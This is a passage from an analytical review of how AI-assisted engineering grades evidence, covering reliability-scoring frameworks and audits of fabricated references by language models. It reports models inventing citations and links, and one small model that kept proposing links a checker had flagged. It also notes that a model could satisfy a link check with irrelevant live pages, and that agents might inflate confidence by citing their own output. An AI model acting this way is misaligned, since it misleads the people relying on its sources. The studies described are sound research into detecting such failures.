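| Strong | A controlled comparison of exactly what the claim describes, a validated benchmark result or a comparably specific measurement, within stated conditions | An experiment that assigns changes at random to review or no review, then counts defects |
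| Directional | Support for a mechanism or the direction of an effect, but not for the complete recommendation, its size or its broad transfer | Smith's comparison of teams that chose review with teams that did not |
| Corroborating | Case reports and practitioners' accounts that make a claim plausible without showing how common the effect is | Companies' accounts of bugs that their reviewers caught |
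| Null or conflicting | A result that fails to show the expected effect or materially limits another claim | An experiment that finds no difference in defects |

Agents label scoped claims because a single paper can support one claim well and another hardly at all. Suppose a paper in a respected journal reports an experiment showing that code review reduces defects in payment software, and its discussion section suggests that two reviewers would be better than one. The experiment is strong evidence for the first claim but provides none for the second, and a label on the journal or the paper would hide that difference.

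Recommendations often combine several claims of this kind. Under Jarmak's rules, agreement among several directional sources does not make a composite recommendation strong. If no controlled study supports the whole recommendation, the monograph narrows it to the part that someone measured, labels it directional, or gives readers a procedure for testing it on their own systems.

A "strong" rating in this scheme requires less than "high certainty" does in GRADE. One controlled comparison can be enough, and the definition has no separate step for imprecision or for disagreement between studies. One of Jarmak's evaluations in the monograph shows that a single comparison can match a claim exactly and still measure only chance. One configuration of an agent beat another by 0.054 on a set of five tasks, but with three runs of each configuration, the lead shrank to 0.0035 and its 95% confidence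 interval included zero. A single task had supplied most of the original lead, and the advantage on that task disappeared with the additional runs.

Jarmak made the final decision on every label the software proposed. The software also ranked the sources, but the ranking affected only the order of screening. Its challenge passes checked for contrary findings, duplicate support, inconsistent labels and claims that bundled several statements, and Jarmak reread the source for each change they suggested.

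Jarmak's recheck of twelve grades shows why someone has to compare the source with the exact wording of the claim. Six grades held because a controlled comparison matched the claim, and the other six fell because the source had not tested the remedy. A study might show that agents with production passwords sometimes delete databases. That would be strong evidence of a danger, but it wouldn't show whether a confirmation prompt prevents the deletions. An agent that matches sources to claims by topic will tend to miss this gap, because the danger and the remedy are described in nearly the same words.

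No independent rater had tested the scheme when the monograph appeared. Jarmak released a random sample of 20 practices with the original labels hidden, and a script to calculate Cohen's kappa, but reported no results from outside readers. Jarmak acknowledges in the monograph that this is awkward, having advised engineers in one chapter to test graders against independent labels before relying on them.

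A practice can be important even when the evidence for it is labeled weak. Jarmak ranked 52 practices by urgency and compared the ranking with whether each had at least one item of strong evidence. The correlation was practically zero (−0.004). Some precautions are urgent even though nobody has run a trial of them. For example, an engineer can check directly whether the same password opens both the live database and the backups, and should not wait for a study of how often shared passwords cause losses. GRADE similarly separates the certainty of evidence from the strength of a recommendation.

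### The First Principles Framework

A label such as "directional" describes one piece of evidence or one claim, but a technical decision usually rests on several. Neither the atlas nor the monograph has a formula for combining them. Gilda and Gilda (2026) propose one in *AI-Assisted Engineering Should Track the Epistemic Status and Temporal Validity*. Their position paper formalises Anatoly Levenchuk's First Principles Framework and gives each claim or decision a reliability score from 0 to 1.

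Four properties limit the score:

| Property | Levels | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Layer: what checks the claim has passed | L0, an unverified conjecture; L1, a logically consistent claim; L2, a claim that a test supports | Ceilings of 0.35, 0.75 and 1.00 |
| Formality: how rigorously someone has expressed the claim | F0, an informal remark; F1, a structured record of trade-offs; F2, a measurement such as a load test; F3, a formal proof | Ceilings of 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 and 1.00 |
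| Context: how closely the evidence matches the user's setting | Same; similar; different, such as an external benchmark; unrelated | Subtract 0, 0.10, 0.40 or 0.90, stopping at zero |
| Expiry: whether the evidence is still in date | In date; past its date | No change; the score becomes 0.10 |

The final score is the smallest number that remains:

R = min(E₁, …, Eₙ, D₁ − p₁, …, Dₘ − pₘ, layer ceiling, formality ceiling)

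Each E is the score of one piece of evidence after any adjustment for context and expiry. Each D is the score of another decision that this one depends on, and p is the context penalty for relying on it.

Suppose a developer says that a new library "felt faster" and ten colleagues agree. The remark is informal, so its score cannot exceed 0.70 however many people repeat it. If nobody has checked it in any other way, it is also an L0 conjecture and cannot exceed 0.35. In one of the paper's examples, a coding assistant recommends the library FastJSON, and three posts on a programming forum mention it. The recommendation stays at L0 until someone tests it. The test finds that FastJSON is 40% slower, and the team drops it.

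Smith's code review study would score higher. A reviewer might give it 0.90 because it is a measurement, then subtract 0.40 because it comes from another company's software, leaving 0.50.

### Mean, product or minimum

The paper's main example is a decision to use Redis, a fast data store, to track user sessions on a website. The decision has three premises. A benchmark shows that Redis can handle enough requests, and scores 0.95. A model of the site's traffic predicts the peak load, but it extrapolates from a blog post and scores 0.70. The vendor's documentation describes how far Redis can scale across machines, and scores 0.90.

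| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.95 + 0.70 + 0.90) ÷ 3 | 0.85 |
| Product | 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | The lowest of the three | 0.70 |

Gilda and Gilda make a good case against the mean. If real traffic reaches three times the forecast, the design fails, and an excellent benchmark will not rescue it. A high mean hides that weakness. They also cite work on AI agents in which the least confident step predicted failure better than any average over all the steps. And the minimum identifies what to fix. In their example, replacing the blog extrapolation with a load test raises the result to 0.90. (A reader who has all three scores can find the lowest without a formula, so this advantage matters mainly when an agent reports only the total.)

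Their case against multiplying the scores is much weaker. They object that it "penalizes more evidence", because two items at 0.90 give 0.81, but the Redis items are premises, and every extra premise is another way for the decision to fail. If the scores are probabilities and the premises fail independently, the chance that all three hold is the product, 0.60.

If the scores are probabilities, the lowest score in a chain of premises is an upper limit on the chance that the decision is sound, so it is a mistake to call it conservative. The premises here have failure chances of 5%, 30% and 10%. If the failures never coincide, they add up to 45% and the decision is sound with probability 0.55. If the benchmark and the documentation are wrong only when the traffic model is also wrong, the total stays at 30% and the probability is 0.70, which equals the minimum. Every other case falls between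 0.55 and 0.70. With independent premises, the gap between the minimum and the chance that all of them hold grows as the chain gets longer. Ten independent premises at 0.90 have a minimum of 0.90, but the chance that all ten hold is about 0.35.

Gilda and Gilda do not explain what scale would justify both taking the minimum score and subtracting penalties. They link their rule to possibilistic logic, a theory of uncertain reasoning in which a chain of inference is only as certain as its least certain step. The scores could therefore be read as a ranking of premises by certainty, which would make the minimum a reasonable choice, as it would not be for ordinary probabilities. But subtracting 0.40 for a change of context would then make little sense, because a ranking does not specify how far apart its levels are.

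### The documentation score

The Redis example also appears to break one of the framework's rules. The documentation scores 0.90 at formality level F1, where the ceiling is 0.85. Gilda and Gilda call these ceilings hard limits that no amount of evidence can exceed, and they say that every knowledge claim has its own formality level and reliability, so the ceiling should apply to the documentation.

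The correction leaves the headline result at 0.70 because the traffic model is still the lowest-scoring item. The mean falls from 0.85 to 0.83 and the product from 0.60 to 0.57. The correction matters more for the proposed repair. Once a load test replaces the blog extrapolation, the decision should reach 0.85 rather than the paper's 0.90, and the documentation becomes the next item to improve.

The score of 0.90 would be allowed if F1 described only the documentation and the decision had a higher level of its own, such as F2, which has a ceiling of 0.95. The full formula leaves room for this reading because it applies a formality ceiling to the decision as a whole. But the reading undermines the purpose of the ceilings, since an informal source could then have any score as long as someone expressed the decision formally. If the paper that defines the rule can make this mistake in a short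 worked example, an agent filling in the same fields will probably make similar ones. Software could easily catch this one by comparing each score with its ceiling.

### Independent evidence for one claim

The conclusion about Redis depended on all three of its premises, but a premise tested by three experiments can still hold if one of the experiments is wrong.

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new cache reduces response times. A certain kind of experiment finds a reduction 80% of the time when the claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false. A positive result is then four times as likely if the claim is true, so it multiplies the odds by four. The starting odds are 1 to 1. If the experiments are independent, meaning that their errors have no common cause, each new positive result multiplies the odds by four again:

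| Positive experiments | Odds that the claim is true | Probability | Minimum of the scores | Product of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

The second and third experiments leave the minimum unchanged and lower the product, even though they support the claim. The product is therefore right for independent premises but badly wrong for independent support. The minimum is too high for long chains and too low for claims that several experiments confirm.

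Gilda and Gilda accept that three independent studies should inspire more confidence than one, but say they "prefer false conservatism to false confidence". They suggest that later versions could detect how the evidence fits together and choose a suitable rule. Yet the rule they list for independent evidence multiplies the scores, so each confirmation lowers the result. Multiplying the chances of error would at least raise it, since three independent experiments that are each wrong 20% of the time are all wrong together only 0.8% of the time. Gilda and Gilda are also inconsistent about whether a rule that raises the score could satisfy their principle that no result may exceed the weakest link. They promise to keep the principle in one place and allow an exception in another, and confirming evidence could raise a score only under the exception.

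Using the minimum to combine supporting evidence has another drawback. Gilda and Gilda describe a decision with sources scored 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30, where the lowest is a blog post that contradicts published benchmarks. An agent could raise the grade from 0.30 to 0.90 by leaving out the blog post, even though a reader would want to know about it. The minimum also treats disagreement as weak support. Jarmak's separate group for null or conflicting evidence handles this case better because it keeps the disagreement visible.

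### Several pages, one report

The calculation with three experiments works only if they are independent. Suppose instead that one company runs the experiment and two news sites repeat its result. If the company's result is wrong, all three pages are wrong. Once the company announces that the cache works, the news sites would repeat the claim whether or not it is true, so their stories multiply the odds by one and the probability stays at 0.80. An agent that counted the three pages as independent results would report 0.98, which puts the chance of error at about one in sixty-five instead of one in five.

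An agent often cannot tell whether one page copied another. In that case it should give the second report less weight than an independent one, but more than none. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and an experiment gives a positive result with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. Two pages report positive results, and the second is equally likely to be a copy of the first or an independent experiment. The probability that both are positive is 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.72 if the claim is true and 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.12 if it is false. The odds that the claim is true therefore rise to 6 to 1, a probability of 0.86, compared with 0.80 if the second report is known to be a copy and 0.94 if it is known to be independent.

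When Brown and Cusati asked Blackbox AI whether code quality depends on the programming language, it offered four links to the same research paper. The links led to a discussion site, a preprint server, an author's own website and another host. A program that counts web addresses would record four sources instead of one.

Jarmak deals with duplicates by giving each practitioner's account an "independence key", an identifier for the incident or claim it came from. Accounts with the same key count once. A practice supported only by practitioners' accounts needs at least two with different keys to enter the main catalogue. Assigning the key is the hard part, because an agent has to trace a page back to its origin, and pages that repeat a press release may not mention the release. Jarmak resolved the ambiguous cases personally.

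Gilda and Gilda also want duplicates to add nothing, and they use this to argue that the minimum is the only acceptable rule. They begin with five conditions. One item keeps its own score, the order of items does not matter, and unrelated evidence has no effect. The result never exceeds the lowest score, and improving an item never lowers the result. The minimum meets all five, but so does the product. To exclude the product they add a further condition, that combining a score with itself leaves it unchanged. Write the combination of x and y as x ∗ y, and assume that combining anything with a perfect score of 1 also leaves it unchanged. Then, whenever x is no greater than y:

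x = x ∗ x ≤ x ∗ y ≤ x ∗ 1 = x

So x ∗ y must equal x, the smaller of the two, and the minimum is the only rule left.

The proof is correct, but the extra condition is broader than its stated justification, that "applying the same evidence twice should not change the result". The condition applies to any equal scores, and two separate experiments can both score 0.80. A formula that uses only the scores must give the same answer for those two experiments as for one experiment that appears twice. To count copies once and still give credit for confirmation, an agent needs a record of where each item came from, which an independence key supplies.

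Once a conclusion is in a shared store such as BERIL Atlas, whose claims are meant to be reused without rereading every project report, a later agent may cite it as a source for the same conclusion. Gilda and Gilda worry that an agent could build up confidence by citing its own earlier output. They require someone outside the process that generated a recommendation to approve it. For now, this must be a human, although they allow that an independent AI verifier might do the job in future. Their audit did not test for circular citations because the projects did not keep the necessary records.

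### Numbers that nobody measured

Gilda and Gilda chose the framework's ceilings and penalties without deriving them from how often informal claims, load tests or external benchmarks have turned out to be right, and they acknowledge that a practitioner could call the ceilings "arbitrary gatekeeping". GRADE's levels are not based on measured frequencies either, but a reader is unlikely to mistake "moderate" for a measurement, whereas they could easily take 0.70 to mean that seven in ten such decisions succeed.

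Modest changes to these choices can change the advice. An external benchmark that scores 0.95 falls to 0.55 under the 0.40 penalty, but only to 0.75 if the penalty is 0.20. In the Redis example, the traffic model extrapolates from a blog post, which seems to be evidence from a different context, but no deduction is shown. If 0.70 is the model's score before the penalty, both the model and the whole decision should score 0.30.

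The inputs are just as uncertain, because the paper gives no procedure for deciding, for example, that the benchmark deserves an evidence score of 0.95 and not 0.85. According to the paper, people never estimate reliability because the formula always calculates it from these scores. But if an agent assigns the scores as it writes, the reliability figure is based on the agent's impressions, even though it looks calculated.

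A team could get better numbers from past decisions by collecting several hundred with known outcomes, grouping them by type of evidence, and counting how often the decisions in each group held up. Gilda and Gilda call for a dataset of this kind so that researchers can learn better rules for combining evidence. Until one exists, the most useful information is probably in the entries behind the score, which show whether anyone ran a test, where, and when.

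### Expiry dates and the audit of 62 decisions

Evidence about software can become outdated. A benchmark of one version of Redis may not apply to the next, and a traffic forecast may fail when a site becomes popular. Under the framework, every piece of evidence has an expiry date, after which the team must test it again, write down a reason for waiting, or retire the decision that relies on it. In one example, a Redis benchmark expires on 15 January 2026, but the team extends it to 1 March because testing before an upgrade due in February would be pointless.

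Gilda and Gilda use Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012, as an example of the harm forgotten assumptions can cause. A new release reused a software flag, which activated trading code dormant since 2003. Nobody had recorded why the old code was still there or when to review it. Gilda and Gilda do not claim that expiry dates would have prevented the loss.

Their own evidence comes from two internal software projects, one with a single developer and the other with two. They went through the projects' records for December 2025 and January 2026 and assigned an expiry date to the evidence behind each of 62 architectural decisions:

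| Project | Decisions | Period of validity | Stale decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web application | 32 | 60 days | 7 (22%) |
| Microservices | 30 | 45 days | 7 (23%) |
| Both | 62 | | 14 (23%) |

The paper reports that 20–25% of decisions had stale evidence within two months. That range is too narrow for 62 decisions. Even if they were a random sample of such decisions, a standard 95% interval would run from about 14% to 34%.

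A larger problem is that "stale" here means only that a date had passed. The periods were chosen after the fact, and the paper admits that shorter periods automatically produce more stale decisions. With 90-day periods, no evidence gathered during those two months could have expired. The study also had no independent record of when a decision had actually stopped being right.

The best support for expiry dates is that 12 of the 14 stale decisions had already come to light during incidents or refactoring (restructuring existing code) and took an average of 4.2 hours to work out, so some of the dates did coincide with real work for the developers. But the paper counts incidents and refactoring together, and only the incidents suggest that something had gone wrong. Its claim that alerts would have caught all 14 in advance is close to circular, because the alerts would use the same dates that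 define the decisions as stale. The audit provides reasonable support for recording dates, but it does not establish how often technical evidence becomes invalid.

The drop to 0.10 at expiry is also abrupt. If the Redis benchmark expired, the whole decision would fall from 0.70 to 0.10, even though the benchmark had been its best-supported premise. Expiry raises the score of evidence against a claim, for example from 0.05 to 0.10. Gilda and Gilda explain that 0.10 means "we no longer know", but many readers will take it to mean "probably wrong" because low numbers elsewhere on the scale mean poor support. Marking the evidence "expired" and leaving its last score visible would avoid this confusion.

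### The framework in a working tool

Haft, a program formerly called quint-code, applies the First Principles Framework to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Each piece of evidence has a formality level, a context level and an expiry date. The agent can frame a problem, propose at least three options and compare them, but only a person can issue the command that records the binding decision. The program rejects the record if required fields are missing. Developers in *To Copilot and Beyond* asked for much the same division of work, and one argued that people should be accountable for the final decision.

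According to its documentation, Haft lowers reliability scores as evidence ages and marks a decision as stale when its score falls below 0.5. If Haft used the penalties from Gilda and Gilda's paper, documentation from a different context could score at most 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45, so any decision that relied on it would count as stale on the day the team made it. The team would have to test everything itself, ignore the warnings, or describe the source as coming from a "similar" context, which would raise the score to 0.75. In the last case, the person approving the decision would see a score well above the threshold and would have to open the source to find out that the context did not match.

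## References that do not exist

A person approving a decision in Haft can open the source behind a score if that source exists. Of all the claims an agent makes about a source, its existence is the easiest to check, and researchers have now checked whether more than 100 million references exist.

### Writing a citation from memory

A language model writes references the same way it writes other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece. If a paper is famous, its authors, title and year appeared together many times in the training data, so the likely words are also the correct ones. For an obscure topic, the model may combine a researcher in the field, a journal that covers it and a plausible title into a reference to a paper that does not exist.

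*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reviews experiments that fit this account. Walters and Wilder found that 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were invented. Each invented citation paired a real journal with an article that did not exist. Linardon and colleagues found fabrication rates of 6% for major depression but 28–29% for binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, which have a smaller literature. *GhostCite* reports rates from 14% to 95% across 13 models.

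Agrawal and colleagues found that models gave inconsistent author lists for references they had invented, but accurate ones for real papers. An auditor can therefore ask a model several times who wrote a paper as an easy first test, though a model that repeats the same mistake will pass it.

### Inventions, corrupted details, wrong identifiers and dead links

Many papers have an identifier such as a DOI, a permanent code that the publisher registers. An agent can get the identifier wrong, the description wrong, or both. The examples in this table are invented.

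| Problem | Example | What a check finds |
|---|---|---|
| Total invention | Nobody wrote Smith 2021 | No index lists the title |
| Real work with corrupted details | Smith's paper exists, but the agent gives the wrong co-author and year | A close match that differs in some fields |
| Identifier that leads to another paper | The DOI opens a paper about bridges | A working link and the wrong title |
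| Dead link | Smith's report was on a company website that has closed | An error message, and perhaps an archived copy |

Rao and colleagues report that Ansari (2026) classified 100 fabricated citations from 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Of these, 66 were entirely invented, 27 were real works with partly corrupted details, 4 had an identifier belonging to another paper, and 3 fell into smaller categories.

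A reader can usually correct a wrong year in a reference, and the paper may still support the claim, but a wholly invented reference leaves the claim with no support. A dead link alone does not show that a reference was fabricated, since the agent may have read the page before it disappeared. Published rates of "hallucinated references" are hard to compare because some researchers count corrupted details and others count only titles that do not exist.

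### What retrieval prevents

A search tool can make invented references almost impossible if the model never writes the reference itself. Tay, who heads data services at a university library in Singapore, describes one such design. The system retrieves records from an index and labels them R1, R2 and so on, and the model cites these labels in its draft. Ordinary code then checks that each label belongs to a retrieved record and sends the draft back if any label does not. The code also fills in the titles and links.

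Tay tested 100 references from two academic search tools, Consensus and Undermind, which appear to use similar designs. An automatic checker matched 93 of them, though 14 of those had small errors such as a wrong year. It flagged the other 7 as suspicious, but all 7 turned out to be real. Finding no fabrications in 100 references is encouraging, but a true rate as high as 3% could produce the same result, and Tay calls the test informal.

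General research agents often lack this safeguard. If the model writes web addresses as part of its text, it can produce one that no search returned. Rao and colleagues suspect that some agents combine the patterns of several retrieved addresses into a new one, but they could not inspect the systems to confirm this.

### Links from commercial systems

Rao and colleagues measured how often this happens by collecting the links in ten commercial systems' answers to 100 research questions. They requested each page and, when a request failed, looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages. They called a broken link "stale" if the archive had a copy and "hallucinated" if it had none. They did not count pages that refused automated visitors, because nearly all of those were live.

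| System | Links | Broken | No archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Four other OpenAI models | 296–402 each | 5.4–8.8% | 5.4–8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

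The paper concludes that deep research agents invent links more often than models that run a single search, with pooled rates of 10.7% and 4.8%. But it tested only two deep research agents, and almost three quarters of their links came from Google's. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its links, which is below the pooled rate for the single-search models. The result shows that Google's agent had a serious problem in 2025, but it is weak evidence about agents in general. Companies have since replaced most of the models tested.

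Rao and colleagues call their rates conservative lower bounds, which is doubtful because the Wayback Machine has no copy of many real pages, and the test counts any of those that go offline as invented. They acknowledge this source of error. The test can also miss invented links, such as when a website responds to a request for a nonexistent page with its home page. The four OpenAI models in the combined row had roughly 110 broken links between them, none of them archived. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models made up every broken address, but it could also happen if the addresses contained something extra, such as a tracking code, that stopped the archive from recognising them.

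Broken links were also more common in some subjects than others. Three newer models answered expert-written questions in 32 fields and produced 168,021 links, of which 8.2% were broken. The rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate varied most, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. These figures include stale links, so they don't show how many links each model invented.

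### Letting the agent check its own links

Rao and colleagues then gave the same three models urlhealth, a small program that tests a link and labels it live, dead, probably hallucinated or unknown. The models could call it while answering and replace links that failed. On 435 questions, the share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

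The improvement is real, but these figures probably overstate it. Between 10% and 20% of the links the models proposed came back as "unknown", mostly because of paywalls and sites that block programs. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 unknown links from the earlier answers in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that share holds after correction, around 2% of the final links are broken, rather than under 1%.

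The tool also depends on the model acting on its results. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, called urlhealth but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still broken. A model can pass the test by replacing a broken link with any live page, even one that doesn't support the claim.

### The audit of 111 million references

An agent that never invents references can still copy a nonexistent one from the bibliography of a real paper. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how many such references the literature now contains by checking 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host papers posted before peer review (preprints), and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

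They searched for each title in an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found matches for 95.1% of references. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works and cleaned up badly extracted titles. A second search left 1.54% unmatched, and they looked for those titles in Google Scholar.

Some real references will always fail such a search, for example because the title is garbled or the journal is obscure. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the unmatched rate before language models came into wide use, when it was fairly stable, and attributed only the later excess to the models. For example, if 1,000 in every 100,000 references had gone unmatched before 2023 and 1,390 did now, they would attribute 390 to language models but could not tell which 390.

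| Archive | Excess share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The paper's headline estimate is 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. The data stop in August, so this figure assumes that the trend continued to December. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the audit covered only a 10% sample. For both reasons, the estimate is no more precise than "about 150,000".

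The estimate would be too high if authors had also begun to cite more real works that the databases lack. That probably explains only a small part of the rise, because the rise was steep, appeared in all four archives and was larger in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44). The estimate may also be too low, because Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so a fabricated reference could pass if other authors had copied it.

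An auditor can't avoid fabricated references by skipping obviously bad papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1. Computer science was among the worst-affected fields, which matters for technical decisions. Zhao and colleagues also checked the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the fabrications remained after peer review.

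### The *Lancet* audit

In May 2026, Maxim Topaz and colleagues published a letter in *The Lancet* on fabricated references in biomedical papers. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), they scanned 2,471,758 papers from PubMed Central's open-access collection, all published between January 2023 and February 2026, and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The share rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

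CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a system that checked whether cited papers exist. The system looked up the unique PubMed number attached to a reference and compared the title on that record with the cited title. If they differed, it searched for the cited title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It counted a title found in none of them as fabricated, and a real title with the wrong number as a reference error.

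These totals are far below those of Zhao and colleagues, who estimated twice as many fabrications in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone. Differences between the two collections can explain little of this gap. The main reason is probably that Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed number, which excluded 23%. A nonexistent paper has no number of its own, so most wholly invented references should be among those excluded. The remaining fabrications are mainly invented titles attached to another paper's number. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) made a similar objection and suggested that publishers' matching software had added many of those numbers.

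The letter's count is therefore best read as a minimum. The letter estimates that 91% of the references it flagged were fabricated, but Practical Neurology notes that it does not estimate how many fabricated references it missed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane told Retraction Watch that the letter lacked "considerable details about the methods". The upward trend is more trustworthy than any single year's figure, because the same method produced every figure and Zhao and colleagues found a similar rise.

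The letter also found that review articles, which agents may rely on for summaries of research, had 57% more fabricated references per paper than other articles. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the letter's authors works. An agent that checked those papers for a correction or retraction notice would almost never have found one.

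### The existence check, step by step

Most programs that check references follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Parse the entry into title, authors, year, place of publication and identifier.
2. Resolve the identifier by asking its registry which work it belongs to.
3. Compare the title, authors and year with that record.
4. If there is no identifier, or the record does not match, search for the title in a second index.
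5. If the result is still doubtful, send the entry to a person.

Suppose the entry is Smith 2021 and its DOI opens an unrelated paper about bridges. A program that stopped at step 2 would pass the entry because the link works, but step 3 finds the mismatch. If step 4 then finds Smith's paper under another DOI, the agent made a repairable mistake. If step 4 finds nothing, a person has to decide whether the paper is missing from the index or does not exist.

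Step 3 needs rules about how exact a match must be. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) requires every word of an academic title to match, ignoring punctuation and capitals. It accepts initials and shortened author lists, and allows a two-year difference between a preprint and its published version. These rules seem sensible because authors' names and dates vary more than titles do between versions of a real paper.

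### CiteAudit's agents and their accuracy

CiteAudit uses several AI agents to check references. An extractor reads the references from a PDF, and a memory agent looks for a similar reference that has already been verified. If it finds none, a web search agent collects pages and a judge agent compares them with the reference. If the judge does not confirm the reference, another agent searches scholarly sources such as Google Scholar and the judge decides again. A planning model chooses the next step but does not judge references.

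The memory step looks like a weak point because it immediately accepts any entry whose similarity score with a verified reference is above 0.92. A fabricated entry that changes one word of a real title could score that high and never reach the judge, whose rules would have rejected it.

Shi and colleagues tested the system on two sets of references, one with fakes they had generated by altering real entries and one with errors that they found in actual manuscripts:

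| | Generated fakes | Errors from manuscripts |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught | 2,428 of 2,500 (97.1%) | 444 of 467 (95.1%) |
| Real references wrongly flagged | 136 of 3,586 (3.8%) | 149 of 2,889 (5.2%) |
| Overall accuracy | 96.6% | 94.9% |

"Fake" here includes references to real works with incorrect details. In 1,500 of the 2,500 generated fakes, the title was correct and only the authors or other details were wrong. The results measure how well CiteAudit finds faulty entries, including many where the claim would still have support.

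The other systems in the test show why a checker needs testing on real bibliographies. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the generated set but 1,379 of the 2,889 (48%) in the manuscript set. The false-flag rate of GPTZero, a commercial detector, rose from 17% to 47%. Shi and colleagues argue that their generated fakes are realistic because GPTZero caught 72% of the fakes in both sets. That comparison leaves out the real references, where performance changed most.

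### When most flags are false

Even an accurate checker will produce mostly false alarms if fabricated references are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 references are fabricated, and a checker catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the real ones:

| | Fabricated | Real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| Passed | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The checker classifies about 98% of references correctly, but only 95 of the 293 it flags, about a third, are fabricated. Its passes are much more reliable, since only 5 of the 9,707 references it passes are fabricated.

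CiteAudit's flags were correct 75% of the time on the manuscript set, where 14% of the references were fake. If only 1% were fake and the error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 606 of 10,000 references, of which about 95, or roughly one in six, would be fake.

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If another index cleared 90% of the 198 false alarms and none of the real fabrications, about 115 flags would remain, and 83% would be correct. Topaz and colleagues ran several filters and four databases in sequence. The whole system must have produced fewer than four false alarms per million references for 91% of their flags to be correct. Such strict filtering may have discarded many real fabrications, but nobody has measured how many.

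### Works that no index lists

Two indexes often have the same gaps. Zhao and colleagues say their method may fail on niche venues, heavily mathematical documents and fields whose references omit titles. Engineers also rely on software documentation, standards, company reports and blog posts, but scholarly indexes leave out most of these. CiteAudit has a looser rule for such sources and accepts a page if the cited title appears as a heading or project name, or describes the page faithfully.

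Even indexed papers can look fabricated. Tay's seven suspicious references had missing DOIs, titles from a different version, a wrong first author or a dropped word, such as "Unseen" for "Cite Unseen". An agent that deleted every reference it could not match would lose real evidence, more of it from small venues than from famous journals.

A search for a fabricated title may succeed, because Google Scholar creates entries for works that it has found only in other papers' bibliographies. Zhao and colleagues found that a growing share of references have such an entry but match no real publication. CiteAudit's judge rejects evidence that consists only of another paper's bibliography and requires an independent record of publication. For an agent's own citations, a saved copy of the page it opened would be better proof than any index.

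### What arXiv does about them

arXiv now treats a fabricated reference as a reason to distrust the whole paper. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. FlowingData (2026) reproduces the announcement, which holds every author responsible for the full contents of a paper. Hallucinated references are one of Dietterich's examples of such evidence. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's paper before arXiv will take it. Tay points out that the announcement came in a thread on X rather than on a formal policy page, although Dietterich also explained the policy to *Nature*.

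The ban is hard to enforce, as the headline of Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* suggests. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 78.8% of fabricated references in submissions got through arXiv's moderation before the ban. Gault (2026) reports that submissions have doubled in two years and moderators are struggling to keep up. On 1 October arXiv began limiting each author to two submissions a month, according to 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Chinese news site. The limit applies regardless of a paper's references, and it has not reduced the load. arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

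The arXiv papers in Zhao and colleagues' audit had about 30 references each, so 42,000 papers a month would contain roughly 1.3 million references. A checker that wrongly flagged 2% of those references would produce about 25,000 false alarms a month, and a moderator would have to examine each one before arXiv could fairly ban anyone.

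## Real sources that do not support the claim

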